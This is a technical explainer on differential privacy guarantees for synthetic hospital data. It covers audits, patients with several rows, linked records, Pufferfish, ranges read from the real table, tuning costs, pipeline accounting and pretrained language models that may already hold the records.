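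In the April audit's setup, adding the target changes one count in each of three tables, so a combined μ of 0.45 implies noise with a sigma of about 3.8. If the target is certainly in the data and only one of her three attributes is secret, the two possible versions of her row differ in a single table, which corresponds to a μ of √2/3.8, or about 0.37. A strong adversary who saw the noisy counts would then correctly guess a secret with two equally likely values 57% of the time. The general conversion from add-remove to replace-one allows μ to double to 0.9, which permits 67%. The attribute bound derived from the membership bound is therefore loose for this generator, even though the membership bound itself is nearly tight.

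An attribute audit can refute a membership guarantee. If an attribute attack is right 60% of the time, the replace-one epsilon is at least 0.41, so the add-remove epsilon must be at least about 0.2.

*Beyond Membership* (2025) audits the replace-one case directly, using planted records that make the substitution of one record for another as detectable as possible. The measured leakage exceeded the epsilon from add-remove accounting and closely matched the replace-one epsilon. The gap came from the definition of neighbours, not from a software error.

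A membership audit still helps the hospital judge how well diagnoses are protected. If it finds a violation, the caps calculated from the stated epsilon are no longer justified, including those on attribute inference. If a tight audit finds none, the hospital has reason to think the code adds the noise it should, at least on data like the auditor's, and can rely on the caps to that extent. A loose audit that finds none is much weaker evidence, because it would also have missed a program that added half the required noise.

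For the same reason, a low empirical epsilon cannot replace a stated one. RAP has no DP guarantee, yet the linear attack's 87.4% accuracy against it converts to an empirical epsilon of 1.9, and the attack's 55.4% accuracy on a release of 100 rows converts to 0.2. Either figure would look respectable in a report.

No suite of tests can demonstrate that a model is incapable of approximately reconstructing any realistic sensitive record. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest saying that tests have demonstrated this, as a way to explain privacy to people who cannot interpret epsilon. Auditors measured zero leakage from MST at an epsilon of 1, but after they changed how they chose a threshold, they measured nearly all the leakage that its noise permits. A hospital can truthfully report which attacks it ran, what access it gave them, how many runs it did, and the lower limit they reached.

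## When the cap does not cover the person or the whole process

Audits look for programs that add less noise than their proofs require. But an attacker can exceed the cap calculated from a stated epsilon even when the program is correct, because that epsilon limits only the effect of one row on one run of one program. A patient may have several rows, or relatives whose rows resemble hers. The hospital may consult the real table before the run, and the generator may build on a language model already trained on the records.

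### A patient with several rows

The hospital's table has had one row per patient so far. Suppose it has one row per visit instead, and the 52-year-old woman came four times. Her diagnosis is in all four rows, so the tables with and without it are no longer neighbours. We can still get from one to the other by changing her rows one at a time, which passes through three intermediate tables T₁, T₂ and T₃. Each table is a neighbour of the next, so with a delta of zero

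Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(T₁) ∈ S] ≤ exp(2ε) · Pr[M(T₂) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ exp(4ε) · Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S]

When one person contributes k rows, the epsilon for that person is k times the per-row epsilon. At a replace-one epsilon of 1 per row, four rows raise the cap on an attacker's accuracy in guessing a 50/50 secret from e/(e + 1), or 73%, to e⁴/(e⁴ + 1), or 98%. Delta grows faster than epsilon, because replacing each row also multiplies the deltas of the later replacements by exp(ε). The same four rows multiply delta by 1 + e + e² + e³, or about 31.

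Attackers can use this room, as a simple example shows. Suppose the hospital publishes only the number of rows with the diagnosis, with Laplace noise that gives a replace-one epsilon of 1. The woman's diagnosis changes the count by 4 instead of 1, but the noise stays the same. The strong adversary subtracts everyone else's rows with the diagnosis from the published count and guesses that she has it if the result is closer to 4 than to 0.

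| Rows the patient has | Cap at k times epsilon | Success of the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 69.7% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 81.6% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 93.2% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.7% |

An attacker who is right 93.2% of the time exceeds the 73.1% cap that the stated epsilon seems to imply, although the program satisfies its guarantee exactly. Under add-remove, which MST and AIM use, changing four rows takes eight steps, so the cap is 99.97%. The cap also rises under Gaussian DP, where k rows multiply μ by k. A replace-one guarantee with μ = 0.27 (about epsilon = 1 at delta = 1/100,000) limits success on a 50/50 secret to 55% for a patient with one row and 71% for a patient with four.

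The hospital can detect the problem by counting rows per patient number before it fits any model. The largest count is the k of the most exposed patient. An audit would probably miss the problem, because auditors normally compare tables that differ in one row.

Ponomareva and colleagues call what a guarantee protects the "privacy unit", and they treat limiting each person's contribution as part of preparing the data. The hospital could merge each patient's visits into one row, or it could keep at most four rows per patient and run the generator at a quarter of the intended epsilon. Merging loses the sequence of visits, while the four-row limit makes the noise about four times as wide and drops part of chronically ill patients' histories. The preparatory steps need the same treatment as the generator. In the AIM-GDP paper, Ganev and colleagues extend the analysis of random selection to people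 with several rows, where having k rows multiplies the parameter ν by k.

### Relatives and other linked records

Suppose the four rows belong to four members of one family, and that an inherited illness affects either all of them or none. The noisy count behaves as before, so the attacker is right about the woman 93.2% of the time. She can withdraw only her own row, and if she does, the illness still changes the count by 3 and the attacker is right 88.8% of the time. DP limits the 4.4 points that her row adds, but does not treat the rest as a leak about her.

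Humphries and colleagues show how the proof of the cap fails for membership inference when records depend on each other. The attacker compares the probability of the release if the target was in the data with its probability if someone else was. If records are independent, the other rows have the same distribution in both cases, so only one row differs and the ratio is at most exp(ε). But if the target's presence makes some other rows more likely, the whole table can differ between the two cases. In the extreme case, where all n records are identical, the only available bound is exp(nε), which comes from changing every row.

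The experiments used classifiers trained with DP, with members drawn from one group of people and non-members from another. The attacks were standard ones that guess "member" when the model fits a record well, and they used no information about the groups. In the most artificial test, a clustering algorithm split the Adult dataset into two dissimilar groups, with 10,000 members taken from one and 10,000 non-members from the other. At an epsilon of 1 and above, membership advantage was close to its maximum of 100 points, although the cap for independent records at an epsilon of 1 is 46 points.

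Natural groups gave smaller effects. Humphries and colleagues trained on heart patients from one of four hospitals and used patients from the other three as non-members. The attack did clearly better than when they shuffled the four groups together. The increase was modest for hospital records from one Texas health region. When they compared two datasets that different researchers had extracted from 1990s US census data, the attack did considerably better than on shuffled records, and DP made little difference. In one test, skewed data mattered more than epsilon. A model trained only on women at an epsilon of 0.01 was about as easy to attack as a model trained on a balanced sample without DP.

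These attacks probably recognise the group more than the person. A Cleveland heart patient left out of the training data would presumably look like a member too. Revealing the group can still cause harm if belonging to it is sensitive, as it is for patients of an HIV clinic. Humphries and colleagues stress that the attacks do not break DP, which does not guarantee that a whole group stays hidden. They did not test synthetic data, but it should expose the same kind of information if it reproduces a hospital's distinctive patterns.

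A data holder could easily overlook this. In the skewed-data tests, the models were about as accurate on new people from the same skewed population as on their training data, so a hospital that checked only against its own held-out patients would see nothing unusual. It would need to compare against records from elsewhere. To find family members among its patients, it could look for shared addresses, surnames or next-of-kin entries, but for infections it has to rely on medical knowledge.

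### Privacy definitions for linked records

If the links between records stay within households, the hospital can protect each household as a unit by dividing epsilon by the size of the largest one. This fails for an infectious disease, because one case can affect almost anyone and the group to protect becomes the whole table.

Pufferfish, a definition that Kifer and Machanavajjhala published in 2014, counts what an attacker learns through other people's records. The data holder lists pairs of secrets, such as "she has the diagnosis" and "she does not", and a set Θ of plausible beliefs about how the data arose, including how records depend on each other. A program satisfies Pufferfish at ε if, for every such pair, every belief θ in Θ and every output ω,

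Pr[M(Data) = ω | s₁, θ] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(Data) = ω | s₂, θ]

The formula resembles differential privacy, but it treats the data as random, as well as the mechanism's output. An attacker who holds one of the listed beliefs can therefore raise the odds on the secret by a factor of at most exp(ε), and this limit includes everything learned from relatives.

The weakness of Pufferfish is repeated release. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three patients whose diagnoses are like independent coin flips. Half the time, a program reports whether patients 2 and 3 each have the same diagnosis as patient 1. Otherwise it reports whether the number of patients with the diagnosis is odd or even. Either report alone leaves every patient's chance of having the diagnosis at 50%, so the program's Pufferfish epsilon is zero. But if one run shows that patients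 2 and 3 both differ from patient 1, and another shows that the number is odd, then only patient 1 has the diagnosis. On average, it takes three runs to reveal all three diagnoses.

Bai and colleagues prove that a set of Pufferfish programs whose epsilons add up, and keep adding up after someone processes the outputs, must also satisfy inequalities like those of DP. A data holder who wants both properties should therefore start from a DP program and convert its epsilon:

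ε(Pufferfish) = b · ε(DP) + a

Here b is the number of table entries most closely tied to the secret, and a is an upper limit on how much the secret can change the log probability of all the other entries. For the family with the inherited illness, b is 4 and a is 0, which gives the group version. For an infection, b might cover the diagnoses of a household of four, and a might be 0.5 for everyone else, so that the secret changes the probability of their records by a factor of at most 1.65. A Pufferfish epsilon of 1 then requires a DP epsilon of (1 − 0.5)/4, or 0.125. Because a is added only once, a second release at the same DP epsilon raises the total to 1.5 instead of 2.

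The conversion also works in reverse, for data that an organisation has already released with DP. Its result is only as accurate as the assumed links. If the true value of a at the chosen b is 1 and the hospital assumed 0.5, the real Pufferfish epsilon can be 0.5 higher than the hospital thinks. The theorem covers only guarantees with a delta of zero, so it excludes MST and AIM, though Bai and colleagues conjecture that similar results hold for other forms of DP.

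### Reading ranges and categories from the real table

Marginal-based generators need a fixed list of cells before they count anything. For a numeric column, the usual software finds the smallest and largest values, divides that range into equal bins, and counts the records in each. After generation, it replaces each binned value with a random number from that bin. The proofs for MST and AIM assume that the range and the list of categories come from outside the real data, for example from a public codebook. Most implementations read them from the real data instead. The AIM paper acknowledges a "cheat" of this kind in its experiments. The noise in the generator can be correct, but the audits still counted such a step as a violation because the packages advertised a guarantee for the entire run.

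Suppose one woman stayed in the hospital for 400 days and no other patient stayed longer than 120. If the longest stay sets the range of the 20 bins, the top bin runs from 380 to 400 days. If noise puts a synthetic patient in that bin, a neighbour who knows that she had by far the longest stay learns its length to within 20 days. Without her row, no synthetic stay could exceed 120 days, so this release would have a probability of zero. Because exp(ε) times zero is still zero, no finite ε covers setting the bins this way.

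Ganev, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Data Domain Extraction on Synthetic Data Privacy*, measured the effect on a table of 4,898 wines with 11 numeric columns. The target wine had values of 289 and 440 in two columns where no other wine exceeded 146.5 and 366.5, respectively. They fitted 200 models with the target and 200 without it, using MST and PrivBayes with an epsilon of 1 for preparation and 1 for the generator. The GroundHog attack computes the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation of each synthetic column, then trains a classifier on these statistics from half of the releases to tell whether the target was in the data.

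| Source of the range | Result of the attack |
|---|---|
| Read directly from the real data | Near-perfect |
| Supplied from outside | Chance, except with one of four ways of cutting bins |
| Estimated from the real data with DP | Chance |

The DP estimate counts the values in intervals that end at powers of two, adds noise to the counts, and keeps only the intervals whose noisy count passes a threshold. The estimated range therefore ends at a power of two that does not depend on one extreme record.

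When the range was supplied or estimated with DP, the attack generally stayed near chance, even with an epsilon of 100 for both data preparation and the generator. It also failed at every epsilon against a target that was unusual but within the range of the other wines. Ganev and colleagues conclude that GroundHog may mainly detect leaked ranges. Its failures are therefore weak evidence that the generators are safe at an epsilon of 100.

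A hospital can detect this problem by checking whether its software takes a list of allowed values as input. If it does not, the software must be getting them from the data. Some packages, such as dpart, print a warning. The hospital can also run the program with and without the patient who has the most extreme values and compare the ranges of the outputs.

### Bins and settings chosen on private data

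An organisation may be tempted to choose the number and position of the bins by trial, because both affect the quality of the synthetic data. Too few bins lose detail, while too many leave so few records in each that the noise outweighs the counts. *The Importance of Being Discrete* (Ganev, Annamalai and colleagues, 2025) tested four binning methods with six generators and three datasets, fitting about 200,000 generative models. Choosing the best method and number of bins improved quality by 9% to 44%, depending on the generator, compared with the usual 20 equal bins.

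If the hospital tries six settings and keeps the one that best matches the real table, its choice depends on the patients' data. Each trial uses part of the privacy budget, even if the hospital deletes the output. With an epsilon of 1 per trial, simple addition gives a total of 6, plus the epsilon used to compare the trials with the real data. If the hospital reports only the winning run's epsilon, the cap for a 50/50 secret appears to be 73.1%, but a total of 6 raises it to 99.8%.

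A formula that does not look at the records' values avoids this cost. Ganev and colleagues use

number of bins = 2 · ∛n / (1 + exp(−ε))

where n is the number of records. For 10,000 patients and an epsilon of 1 it gives about 31 bins. It did better on average than any fixed number or rival formula they tried. Under an add-remove guarantee the exact n is itself private, so the hospital should use a rounded public figure or a noisy count. Another option is to tune the settings on a public table that resembles the private one.

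Tuning on the real table may leave no trace outside the project's records. If the hospital logs every run on that table, including abandoned ones, it can add up the total privacy loss. Decisions people make after seeing the data belong in the log too. If an analyst drops a column after noticing that only two patients have a value in it, those two patients have affected the release.

### Accounting for the whole process

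The simplest way to account for the whole process is to add up the epsilons of all its steps, as for separate releases. In the wine experiment, preparation and generation each had an epsilon of 1, so using only the generator's epsilon would understate the replace-one cap for a 50/50 secret by 15 percentage points.

Adding up the privacy loss of each step overstates the total when there are many steps. The AIM-GDP paper by Ganev and colleagues gives a tighter method for an entire pipeline. The program first makes a series of noisy choices to find bin edges that split the records in each numeric column into groups of roughly equal size. For columns with an open list of categories, it counts each category, adds bell-curve noise, and keeps only categories whose noisy count passes a threshold. A disease that only one patient has would almost always drop out at this step. AIM-GDP then generates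 the rows.

To combine the steps, the method tracks the whole distribution of the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio between a release's probability under two neighbouring tables. The losses of successive steps add up, so software can calculate the distribution of the total. A procedure called MixCal then sets the noise:

1. It starts with a provisional total budget and gives 10% to preparation and 90% to generation.
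2. It sets the noise in each step to match its share.
3. It calculates the epsilon of the complete pipeline.
4. It raises or lowers the provisional budget and repeats until that epsilon equals the target.

The hospital can then publish one epsilon that covers everything from the raw table to the synthetic rows, and calculate its cap from that figure.

This protection can reduce data quality. In the 2025 study, estimating ranges with DP reduced quality by about 2.5% for three of the binning methods and 8% for the fourth. In the AIM-GDP experiments, the average error in two-column tables was 0.027 with private preparation and 0.022 with ready-made categories. Private preparation raised the error for mostly numeric datasets and lowered it for mostly categorical ones.

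### Models that may have read the records already

Some generators start from a pretrained language model and fine-tune it on the private records with DP. The guarantee compares fine-tuning with and without the woman's record. If the pretraining text already contained a copy of her record, the model may output her diagnosis in both cases, and the two outputs can still be almost identical, as DP requires. Even an epsilon of zero, which means publishing text from the model without fine-tuning, would not protect her.

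Maurya and Priyanshu (2025), in *When Privacy Guarantees Meet Pre-Trained LLMs*, describe a scenario in which a company releases synthetic financial data with a DP guarantee, and two days later security researchers find real customers' names and email addresses in it. *SynBench* (2025), a benchmark for DP text generation, reports what it calls the first empirical evidence that using public datasets can invalidate claimed guarantees, because pretrained models may have been trained on them. The benchmark used a membership attack designed for synthetic text.

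Attacking the base model before fine-tuning tests for this problem. *Simple Yet Effective* (2025) did this for language models fine-tuned on Chinese legal documents, without DP, by several parties that kept their data separate. The attack extracted 5,165 personal details from a fine-tuned version of Qwen, and 4,611 of them (89%) could also be extracted from the base version. For Baichuan2, the share was 84%. At most 11% and 16% of the details, respectively, could therefore be due to fine-tuning. Even those figures are uncertain because the set of extracted details varies between versions anyway, and the base version of Qwen also produced 308 details that the fine-tuned one did not.

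The risk depends on the model and the records. *Differentially Private Tabular Data Synthesis using Large Language Models* (2024) found no significant overlap between its test tables and what Llama-2 7B had learned, but it found signs that GPT-4 had memorised public tables. *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* (2022) expects little overlap in many real uses, since hospital records rarely resemble public web text. It warns that benchmarks differ because their "private" data are often no more sensitive than the pretraining data. Good results on a table like Adult may therefore partly reflect what the model learned in pretraining, and an attack on that table may succeed for the same reason.

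Adding more noise during fine-tuning cannot fix this, because the information is already in the pretrained model. A guarantee for the whole process would have to cover pretraining, but developers rarely disclose what text they used, and even more rarely train with DP. The hospital can choose a model with a published training corpus and search that corpus for its patients' information, or choose a model whose training ended before the hospital created its records. It can also use MST or AIM, which do not use a pretrained model. Removing everything that looks like a name or an email address from the output does not weaken the guarantee, because that filter does not use the real table. Deleting only the synthetic rows that match real patients does use the table, so that filter would need its own share of the privacy budget.
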